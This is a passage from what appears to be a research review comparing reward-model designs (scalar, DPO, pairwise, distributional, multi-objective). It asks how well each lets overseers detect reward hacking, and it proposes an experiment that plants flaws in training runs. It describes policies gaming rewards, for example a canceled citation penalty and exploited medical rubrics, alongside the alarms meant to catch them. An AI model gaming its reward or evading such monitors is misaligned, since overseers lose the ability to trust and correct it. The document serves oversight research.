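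| Shows hidden context? | No | No | No | Can suggest that something is missing | Only qualities someone has named |
| Shows disagreement between people? | No | No | Gives the split, but can't tell a firm split from indifference | Partly, with suitable labels | No, but shows conflicts between qualities |
| What can an overseer inspect? | Scores and internal features | The policy's own probabilities | Loops of preferences and unlabeled axes | Spread and low quantiles | Named scores and their weights |
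| What alarm does it give? | A detector trained on its activations | None tested | Drift between axes | A wide spread of scores | One score falling as the total rises |
| What does the data cost? | Least, because comparisons share information | Same as scalar | More votes per pair | Ratings or strength of preference | Ratings of each quality, or rubrics |
| How good is the evidence for the alarm? | Less hacking in three kinds of task | None | Better policies, but no false-alarm rate | Modest at finding divided pairs | Individual cases |

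The models that represent more about preferences don't have the best-tested warning signals. Only pairwise models show cycles directly, but their warning signal is based on the balance between axes, and the experiments give little reason to think that cycles contribute to it. Distributional models can help find pairs that divide people, but a wide spread indicates disagreement rather than exploitation.

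Multi-objective models give the most readable warning. When the reward rises while evaluation scores fall, Verma advises checking the reward's components first and then auditing the policy's behavior. Checking the components would work for the canceled citation penalty, but the medical rubrics need the behavioral audit.

DPO is the least useful for alerting an overseer to failures, because its implicit reward changes with the policy and so can't serve as a fixed point of comparison. A developer who wants one has to train a separate model. Outside evaluations, stress tests and agents that read training logs remain available whichever model the developer uses.

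Most of these results describe what algorithms detect rather than what people notice. No published experiment seems to have compared how many failures overseers catch with different kinds of reward model. The closest is a robotics user study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which tests whether people correct a robot arm more usefully when an explanation names the feature its reward has neglected than when they only watch the arm move. The study compares ways of explaining a reward while keeping the type of reward model fixed.

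The missing experiment would be fairly easy to build with Wang, Hao and colleagues' tools. A team could plant known flaws in some training runs and leave others clean, fit each kind of model to the same pool of labels, and give every overseer the same amount of time. The team would need to count false alarms as well as catches, because an overseer could catch every flaw by flagging every run.
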